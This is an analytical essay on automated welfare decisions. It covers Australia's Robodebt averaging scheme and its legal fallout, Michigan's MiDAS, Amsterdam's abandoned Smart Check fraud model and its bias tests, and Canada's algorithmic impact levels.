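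## Robodebt: automated welfare debts and the right to challenge them

Between 2015 and 2020 the Australian government used an automated system, nicknamed Robodebt, to reclaim money from people who had received welfare benefits. Robodebt's calculations became debts unless the person affected could disprove them, so the government had fully delegated the decision to the system, whereas a bail score only advises a judge. The system did not use machine learning, and its central error was a single step of arithmetic. It ran for years even though Australia had a tribunal, an ombudsman and courts that might have stopped it early.

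### How the system calculated a debt

In Australia, income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that someone who loses their shifts gets more help straight away. Recipients report their earnings to the benefits agency, Centrelink. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker, often as a total for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the two sets of figures. The process had five steps:

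1. The system compared an employer's total with the earnings the person had reported.
2. If the two differed, it sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, agreed with the employer's total or gave an explanation that the department rejected, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the employer's dates.
4. It recalculated the person's benefit for each fortnight from this average and treated any excess payment as a debt.
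5. It added a 10 per cent penalty. The department then took the money out of current benefits or tax refunds, or sent in debt collectors.

Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the 13 fortnights from January to June, and truthfully reports no earnings. To keep the sums simple, assume that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The system divides A$13,000 by 26 fortnights and calculates that she earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year.

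| Each fortnight from January to June | Using her real income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$350 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$200 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$2,600, and the penalty raises it to A$2,860. In fact she owes nothing.

If her employer had given the tax office the exact dates of her job, the system would have spread the A$13,000 over the first 13 fortnights and found no overpayment. But employers only had to give the tax year. She could also have ended up with a debt by cooperating. The letter asked people to confirm the employer's name and the total, both correct in her case, but did not warn that the system would then average the total and raise a debt.

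Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, who seldom need benefits for part of the year. Professor Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the scheme, points out on Austaxpolicy that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Some of the discrepancies came from real overpayments, since people with irregular work can easily misreport their earnings. For years, the department had used tax data to find these overpayments. Officers chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if that did not settle the matter, required employers to provide details. Robodebt kept the data-matching but dropped most of the investigation. The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years alone. The budget package containing the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion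 over five years, which was possible only if officials did hardly any work on the files.

### Legal advice and court cases

These figures come from the overview of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry. The blog barnoldlaw (2023) reprints the overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that the government had received warnings about the scheme's legality before it began.

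In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be unlawful because the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. Ministers were briefed in February 2015 that the plan would need legislation. Parliament might well have refused to pass it, since it would have had to change what people had been entitled to years earlier. The proposal that went to cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

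The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that one official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because a criminal court could not have used their key admissions.

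The Ombudsman began investigating after newspapers ran many stories of false debts in December 2016. Social Services gave him new legal advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, along with a false explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied. In April 2017 he reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and from then on ministers quoted him when responding to critics. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised, in a draft, that averaging was not permissible. Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

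Two welfare recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General. In September, he concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's income was steady over exactly the dates the employer reported. The government then conceded the second case, *Amato*, and in November 2019 the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

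The government ended the scheme in 2020. It cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts and refunded the A$746 million of this that about 381,000 people had already paid. These figures measure how widely the government used the unlawful method, not its error rate, because they include every debt that relied even partly on averaging, including some owed by people who had been overpaid.

The government also paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022 under a first class action settlement. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, and Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that further evidence had convinced the applicants that the settlement was unfair. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* said this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian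 history. With legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, the total is A$548.5 million. The Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed sum should receive it by March 2027, but individually assessed payments will not start until mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 could therefore wait 12 years for full compensation. The Commission also heard of suicides, which refunds cannot reverse.

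### What a simple test would have shown

In 2014 an assistant director at Human Services objected that the proposal was going forward without testing, as Macdonald reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023). The department ran pilots in 2015, with staff doing by hand much of what the software would later do, but did not properly evaluate them before the full launch in September 2016, when the scheme went from about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week. Nobody had tested the online screens with the people who would have to use them. The software sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, or counted the same job twice when an employer's name appeared in two versions.

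Only about 40 per cent of people in the pilots made contact after receiving a letter, so the department could have predicted that most cases would end in averaging. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had been through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaged earnings.

The department could have tested averaging by checking a small random sample of averaged debts against payslips from employers. Even if only one debt in five had been wrong, the chance of finding no wrong debts in a sample of 20 would have been 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. The department could also have tested averaging on the thousands of debts from old manual reviews that officers had already checked against employers' records. Those reviews covered the most suspicious cases, so averaging would probably have looked more accurate on them than on ordinary cases, but they would still have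 been a useful first check.

The Ombudsman's report shows how an evaluation can miss this kind of error. He examined the department's "business rules", the software's instructions, and concluded that they accurately reflected the law. Apart from its technical faults, the software largely followed them. Testing whether a system applies a rule correctly is worthwhile only if the rule is the one parliament enacted, and these rules replaced the question of what a person earned in a given fortnight with a different one.

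### Why the right to appeal did not stop the scheme

On paper, people had many chances to challenge a Robodebt debt. They could correct the tax figures before the department raised the debt, ask for a review afterwards, appeal to a tribunal and finally go to court. The government relied on the first of these in its defence, arguing that it averaged tax data only when people had failed to provide anything better, and that the averages were then the best available evidence.

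This argument has some merit, because people who had been overpaid would have a good reason to ignore letters if that forced an agency to drop the case. But Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the department had the power to compel the production of payslips and bank statements itself. Instead it left recipients to produce these records, for periods up to five years back, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some former workers did not want to contact a boss they had fallen out with.

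Many people also never got the chance to respond. The department wrote to old postal addresses and to online accounts that former recipients had stopped checking, so some first heard of their debt from a debt collector. It left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would have to reply online. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. The woman in the example would have seen a demand for A$2,860 but no sign that the department thought she had earned A$500 in a fortnight when she had no job. Some people who received these demands paid money they did not owe.

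A few people did reach the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many of them won. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), by Justice Kyrou, then the tribunal's president, reports that between 2016 and 2022, 431 first-level decisions questioned the legal basis for averaging and around 114 accepted it in the circumstances of the case. The department lost on this point about four times out of five. But these roughly 545 decisions amount to only about one for every 700 people who later got refunds.

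If the department had judged its accuracy by the number of successful appeals, it would have thought it was doing very well. This is another form of the selective labels problem, because the department learned the correct size of a debt mainly when someone had the knowledge, documents and confidence to challenge it. Its records did not distinguish people who gave up from those who owed the money.

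The tribunal's rulings also changed nothing for anyone else. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaging was unlawful. He had asked the department to address specific legal questions, and it did not answer two of them in its written submissions. The department did not appeal to the tribunal's second level, which usually publishes its decisions. The first level sat in private and published nothing, so neither the public nor other appellants learned of the ruling. In May 2018 an internal recommendation was not to appeal another loss, because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

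The department's excuse for continuing was that some tribunal members had accepted averaging. Their disagreement was a good reason to seek a binding ruling, but the department avoided seeking one. Information about the tribunal's rulings also did not spread widely within the department. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

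### Michigan and South Africa

Michigan made a similar mistake with a harsher penalty. It laid off staff at its unemployment agency and bought a US$46 million system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. *Technology and Public Law*, a chapter on automation in government, explains that MiDAS treated any discrepancy in a claimant's data as evidence of illegal conduct and automatically entered a finding against them. The system had a 93 per cent error rate and falsely accused more than 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015.

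Treating a discrepancy as fraud was even less justified than treating it as a debt, as Robodebt did, because fraud requires intent. Two records can differ because of a typing error, and even someone who was overpaid may have made an honest mistake. Michigan added a penalty of 400 per cent of the amount owing, plus interest, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. With that penalty, the false overpayment of A$2,600 in the earlier example would have become A$13,000, as much as the woman had earned all year. About 1,100 of the accused filed for bankruptcy.

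In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to stop using MiDAS's automated functions without human review. The Michigan Supreme Court decided in 2022 that people could seek damages from state agencies that violated their constitutional rights. In January 2023, the state settled a class action for US$20 million, about US$500 for each person falsely accused. The system had collected over US$60 million in four years, so compensation on this scale does little to deter a state from trying something similar.

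South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant went wrong at an earlier stage, with software turning people away before they received any money. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued in July 2023, arguing that the rules irrationally and unfairly denied help to millions of people who were entitled to it. In a judgment now under appeal, the High Court struck down regulations including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks, as Gaffley explains for Wits University. The court also found that the online-only process affected the constitutional rights to equality and social security.

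The South African case also shows that the right remedy depends on the type of decision. An Australian who disputed a debt needed the department not to collect it until someone had checked the calculation. A similar pause would not help a South African who has been refused a grant, because it would leave them with no income. They need either a very quick answer or provisional payments while they wait.

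### What a working right to challenge requires

All three governments had some procedure for challenging a decision, but they lacked the practical conditions for people to use it and for the results to have an effect.

People have to know about the decision in time to respond. A letter to an old address does not give them that notice, and an agency should not treat silence as agreement when most people in its own pilot did not reply. The agency can contact people another way, or get the missing facts from their employers, before it raises a debt.

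They also need reasons specific enough to check. Telling the recipient "we assumed you earned A$500 in the first fortnight of March" would have exposed the error in the example. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain in plain language how their automated systems work, and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Recipients could then check the facts about themselves, and experts could check the method, which few recipients could do alone.

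An agency should stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it. The Commission recommended this too, unless a law expressly allows recovery to continue. Some people will object only to gain time, but a delay usually does the agency little harm, and a wrong deduction can leave a poor household unable to pay the rent. Suspension also gives the agency a reason to resolve disputes quickly, because it can't collect the money until it does.

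Somebody must then have the power to correct the result. In Australian aged care, an algorithm determines how much funding older people receive for support at home. Until recently, staff could not override it even when they thought it was wrong, a restriction that lasted most of a year, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed overrides, but only where a result is "clearly incorrect". The reviewer also needs enough time and information to form an independent view, or automation bias will lead them to approve the algorithm's output.

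Robodebt could have met all of these conditions and still continued. When the tribunal ruled against the department, the department generally complied in that case but kept applying the same method to everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* lists agencies' handling of tribunal rulings among the reasons the scheme survived. Repeated errors must therefore be reported to someone who can stop the system.

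Parliament created part of such a route when it replaced the old tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal in October 2024. Kyrou describes five mechanisms in the bill. The tribunal must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems and publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications. It can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and it can send an important issue to a senior panel, whose decision most other members must take into account in similar cases. The bill also revived the Administrative Review Council, a watchdog for the whole system that lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget.

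Kyrou thinks these powers would have led the tribunal to address Robodebt by March 2017. He may be right about publicity, since the department would have found it much harder to keep Carney's ruling out of public view. But telling a minister about a fault does not oblige the minister to act, and Robodebt's ministers spent 2017 defending the scheme. The mechanisms also depend on people appealing. Large language models may lead more people to do so, because they make appeals much easier to write. Boughey says in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they have already drastically increased the workload of many tribunals and complaints bodies. More appeals should expose more errors, but a tribunal with a huge backlog may be slow to notice that the errors share a cause.

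Regular audits could detect errors without relying on appeals. An independent body could recalculate a random sample of decisions every month, including undisputed ones, and publish the error rate. The law could require an agency to stop issuing new automated decisions once that rate passed a fixed limit. Parliament should set the limit before the system starts, because how much error to tolerate is a value choice.

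### Australia's unfinished reform

In 2023 the Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted the recommendation, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* points out that it was only to "consider" such laws. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation on transparency and safeguards that ended in January 2025.

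In July 2026, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a press release by the ministers Rowland, Wells and colleagues, committed the government in one sentence to developing a framework to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies. It mentions fairness, accuracy and transparency, but does not promise individual notice, reasons for decisions, suspension of debt recovery, human correction or a power to halt a faulty system. The reform may eventually provide all of these.

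A separate rule takes effect on 10 December 2026. According to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026), it will require organisations to state in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information their programs use and the kinds of significant decisions those programs make. This will help journalists and researchers find out where automation is used. It would have done little for someone with a Robodebt letter, who needed to know how the department had calculated their debt.

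Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the most detailed proposal, a private member's bill, on 7 September 2026. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, let humans override high-risk decisions and give people a right to fast review. OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), adds that agencies would have to assess risks in advance and explain automated decisions to the people affected. These provisions cover notice, reasons and human correction fairly well, but they would not automatically stop a system when errors accumulate. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

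Agencies decide for themselves when a faulty system is fit to use again. In 2024 the employment department began suspending some of Australia's most severe automated welfare penalties because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. Brookes, in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (2026), reports that the department confirmed in October 2026 that the penalties would resume and said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates object that the government has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions.

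## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a trial before delegation, and why the city stopped

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software to find mistakes in welfare cases. Australia had launched Robodebt, which had the same aim, without properly evaluating its own pilots. Amsterdam checked its system for bias, tried it on real applicants for a few months and then abandoned it.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts. Rotterdam chose which welfare recipients to re-examine using a risk score built only from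 data on people officials had already re-examined, according to Gemeente.nu, a local government news site. In 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found the score biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Rotterdam has since switched it off. Kersing's 2026 dissertation on the city's welfare services found that such tools amplified inequality and that trust was eroding.

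### How the system worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and can refer it to the enforcement department if it seems doubtful. Investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and the investigation can delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told reporters that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

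The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and treat different groups more equally. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. Recipients have to repay any money they were not entitled to, and according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer and More* (2025), the city's aim was to prevent such debts rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

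The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They used an explainable boosting machine, which essentially adds up a separate contribution from each input, so an official could see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised the score. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

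According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department decided on the benefit. The city therefore said there was no automated decision-making. That was true of the decision on the benefit, but the model selected which applications went to enforcement first. The others went through ordinary processing, where staff could still refer them for investigation.

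The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. These covered only people whom officials had already found suspicious, so the selective labels problem returned. More than half of the cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of all beneficiaries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

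### The tests before launch

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. For the first model, this share was 17.7 per cent among non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent among Dutch ones. But the same model looked biased against Dutch applicants when measured by the share of flags that were wrong, which was 39.6 per cent for Dutch applicants and 33.3 per cent for non-Dutch ones. As with COMPAS, a model cannot be equally fair by every measure when base rates differ between groups.

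The city's measure can also hide unequal treatment of people who have done nothing wrong. Figures from Lighthouse Reports imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applications were worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applications in each group, the city would have called it fair. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, 37 per cent of the non-Dutch would have been flagged, compared with 28 per cent of the Dutch, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had nothing to investigate.

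The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before introducing such a system, and found biases in the opposite direction.

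To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the statistical link between non-Western nationality and being worth investigating, which the model had picked up through other facts about applicants. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate.

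The city did not try to correct other biases. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the gap widened after the reweighting. Even so, the retrained model looked fairer overall than the caseworkers, and internal tests suggested it was 20 per cent more accurate.

### The live pilot

The pilot took place in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage:

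| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before launch | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. These investigations were hardly any more likely to find a problem than those started by caseworkers.

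The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts can't both be right about the same comparison, because more investigations with the same success rate mean more false positives. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing because it published the numbers behind its findings. However, the city ran the calculations itself, for privacy reasons, and could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

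The city probably also lacked a live baseline for comparing the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports' methodology states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. According to the register entry, an employee reviewed applications only after the model had flagged them, which could explain both descriptions. That review could not show which applications caseworkers would have flagged themselves.

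### Why the bias changed direction

The excess of investigations is easier to explain than the change in bias. If half of the training cases were worth investigating but only 7 per cent of new applications are, the odds of a problem are 1 to 1 in the training data and 7 to 93 among applicants, so the model overstates the odds by a factor of about 13.3. At the threshold score of 0.56, the model's odds are 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. Dividing by 13.3 gives 0.096 to 1, a real probability of about 9 per cent. To flag only people with at least a 56 per cent chance of a problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

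This calculation assumes that the two groups differed only in how common problems were, and that caseworkers' 7 per cent was about the right share. The real figures may differ, but Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the bias against Dutch applicants and women. The reweighting may have overcorrected, because the city had chosen it to close a gap in one set of data, and that gap may have been smaller among applicants in 2023. This explains the bias against Dutch applicants better than the bias against women, because the city had not tried to correct for sex.

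The reviewers may also have applied different standards. A "false positive" meant that an investigator disagreed with the model. Before the launch, experts rechecked old applications with nothing at stake for the applicants, while in the pilot investigators handled live claims.

Some of the change may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 100 of them. If the rate for women was 22 per cent higher, it would have wrongly flagged 122 women. A gap at least this large would appear in about one pilot in nine even if the model treated men and women equally. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the city would have needed about 5,000 applications. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to continue testing for 12 months, which would have supplied roughly that number at the same pace.

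The tests on past applications were still useful because they exposed a serious bias before it could affect anyone. But such tests are much less useful for showing that a system is ready, even when a correction succeeds on past data. The city could have strengthened the evidence by holding back the most recent applications to test the finished model, and by investigating a random sample of people the model had not flagged. During the pilot, caseworkers could have screened the same applications without seeing the model's output.

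### The objections of welfare recipients

In late 2021 the city consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. It objected to treating characteristics such as age as signs of fraud, to the use of so much personal data, and to the lack of democratic control. It also argued that the system was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

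The developers responded by removing age and other variables, which addressed part of the discrimination complaint, but not the objection to scoring welfare applicants at all. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system, which may explain the council's opposition but doesn't answer its argument.

Officials had two better replies. Until 2007 the city had visited the home of every applicant, and Bodaar wanted to check only the people who needed it. The city was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt, so the 3 per cent figure understates what it hoped to find. But sending people to an enforcement department is a harsh way to help them with their paperwork. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said the council had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory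 too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with problems that even a perfectly unbiased model would not have changed: benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for documents, and officials' distrust of recipients.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave hard-to-detect biases against smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.

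### The case against predictive optimization

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues make a more general argument in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They are concerned with systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They studied eight such systems in detail, including COMPAS, and concluded that seven objections applied to all of them. Most of these apply to Smart Check at least in part:

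1. Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions. An investigation is a sensible response to some faulty applications, but a phone call might correct an honest mistake with less distress.
2. The available data may not measure what the agency cares about. Amsterdam wanted to prevent debts, but it trained the model on investigators' opinions about which cases deserved attention.
3. The people in the training data may differ from those the system will judge. In Amsterdam they differed greatly.
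4. Social outcomes are hard to predict. This objection is weaker here, because Smart Check looked for problems in an application that someone had already submitted. De Zwart's complaint that the city was judging unpredictable future behaviour has the same weakness.
5. Technical corrections cannot be relied on to remove unequal performance between groups. The pilot supports this, although it was too small to rule out chance.
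6. A proper process for contesting decisions uses up the savings from automation. Amsterdam kept three employees between a flag and a refusal, so the software could save work only at the first screening.
7. People may change their behaviour to suit the system. The pilot was too short to test this.

Wang and colleagues argue that redesigning a system does not easily overcome these objections. Amsterdam's serious attempt failed, but one short pilot with a badly set threshold is weak evidence that every attempt would fail. Several of the objections also apply to caseworkers, who have their own biases and learn from the same past investigations. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why we should hold an AI system to a higher standard than the people it would replace.

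Wang and colleagues' more modest conclusion is that developers should have to show that their system isn't harmful. This seems right for Smart Check. A city that wants to change how it selects vulnerable people for investigation should have evidence that the change will help, even if the existing method is also flawed.

### What made it possible to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in November 2023. The city council agreed in April 2024 not to extend the pilot or develop the system further.

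Several features of the project made it easier to stop than Robodebt. The team had agreed before the pilot to judge the model on bias and on whether it outperformed caseworkers, and knew the city would cancel the project if the team could not correct the bias. Fewer than 1,600 people had gone through the system. The caseworkers were still in their jobs, so the city could return to its old process at once. The city had also spent relatively little, about €500,000 by its own rough estimate plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The saving it hoped for was tiny compared with the one the Australian government was counting on.

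However, the city's condition for continuing was badly specified. Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot can provide that certainty, and the caseworkers would have failed the same test. The city could instead have set a maximum acceptable gap between groups, worked out how many applications it needed to measure that gap, and decided in advance what to do if the result was unclear. How large a gap to accept is a value choice, so the elected council should have made it. But council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

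The city's decision to stop was defensible. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that it meant going back to a biased process. But if Lighthouse Reports' figures are correct, the model was no better than caseworkers at finding problems, so the city had no clear benefit to weigh against the risk of new biases.

### What the Dutch have done since

Bodaar said in March 2025 that Amsterdam has ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, but the city has not ruled out algorithms elsewhere. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the city's audit office, the city executive called a ban undesirable and unnecessary, but promised that high-risk algorithms would in future need the executive's approval.

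The city has been slower to deal with bias among its staff, and by mid-2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on the subject. In a letter to the city council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), Groot Wassink accepted that the city cannot eliminate human bias and said that a second employee checks every decision on a welfare application. He also announced a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. Random checks would show how often officials miss problems among people they do not suspect, which the data behind Smart Check could not show.

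Other Dutch bodies have had trouble making risk profiles fair. According to an entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, apparently Rotterdam's, it is "currently not possible" to develop an improved risk model that fits the city's policy. Until 2023, the national student finance agency selected students for checks using simple rules that contributed to indirect discrimination. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias* (2025) used that case to test a method for finding bias when an agency has no data on applicants' demographic groups. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, while Amnesty International opposes any use of AI in such decisions.

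Amsterdam does use software to help people get money they are entitled to. Since July 2025 a tool has identified requests for municipal tax relief that qualify, and an employee makes the final decision, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. The city has gone further with a benefit for the self-employed, where a decision tree grants about 5 per cent of applications without an employee and sends doubtful ones to a person, according to the register's *Application form Bbz*. Such systems still need up-to-date records. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, gives the example of someone whose wealth used to disqualify them from a benefit but no longer does. With the self-employed benefit, an outdated record like this should at worst send the application to an employee, because the software cannot refuse the benefit.

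## Canada's impact levels: tying automation to reversibility

One of Amsterdam's systems can grant a benefit but cannot refuse one, so its errors are unlikely to leave anyone without money. Canada's federal government has a general rule with a similar purpose. Departments may automate a decision more fully if its effects are small, brief and easy to undo. The rule is in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019 and was revised in 2025. It comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which serves the cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration.

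The directive covers software that makes an administrative decision, or an assessment that contributes to one. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies even if the automation is partial and an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid the rules by having someone sign off on the software's output.

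### How answers become a level

A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts designing a system and again before launch, and publishes the final results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, gives the current scoring rules. There are 65 questions about risk:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
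|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact, including reversibility | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of those points, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. It then divides the risk score by 169 to get a percentage. Up to 25 per cent is Level I, up to 50 is Level II, up to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

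Suppose a system has 95 risk points, or 56 per cent of the maximum. That puts it at Level III, where a human has to make the final decision. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the system's score falls to 80.75, or 48 per cent. That puts it at Level II, where it may decide alone. Some mitigation measures, such as a good appeal process, make mistakes easier to correct. Others, such as consulting interest groups, may improve the design without making any single decision easier to reverse.

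Adding up the points also lets low risk in one area offset severe effects in another. A system with the highest possible scores for project, type of decision and impact, but zero in the other three areas, would have 82 points, or 48.5 per cent, which is still Level II. No real system is likely to have exactly this profile, since nearly all use some sensitive data. But a safer design would let a sufficiently bad answer about impact set a minimum level.

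If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it has to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it has the opposite effect for risk questions, since a department that has never studied how long its mistakes affect people gets a lower risk score than one that has found the effects last for years.

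### What each level requires

The Secretariat published a draft of the revised directive in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The main differences between levels are the same in the 2023 version and the draft:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual effects | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible and short-term | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
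| Explanation | General, published | Individual, for any refusal | Individual, for any refusal | Individual, for any refusal |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human makes it | A human makes it |
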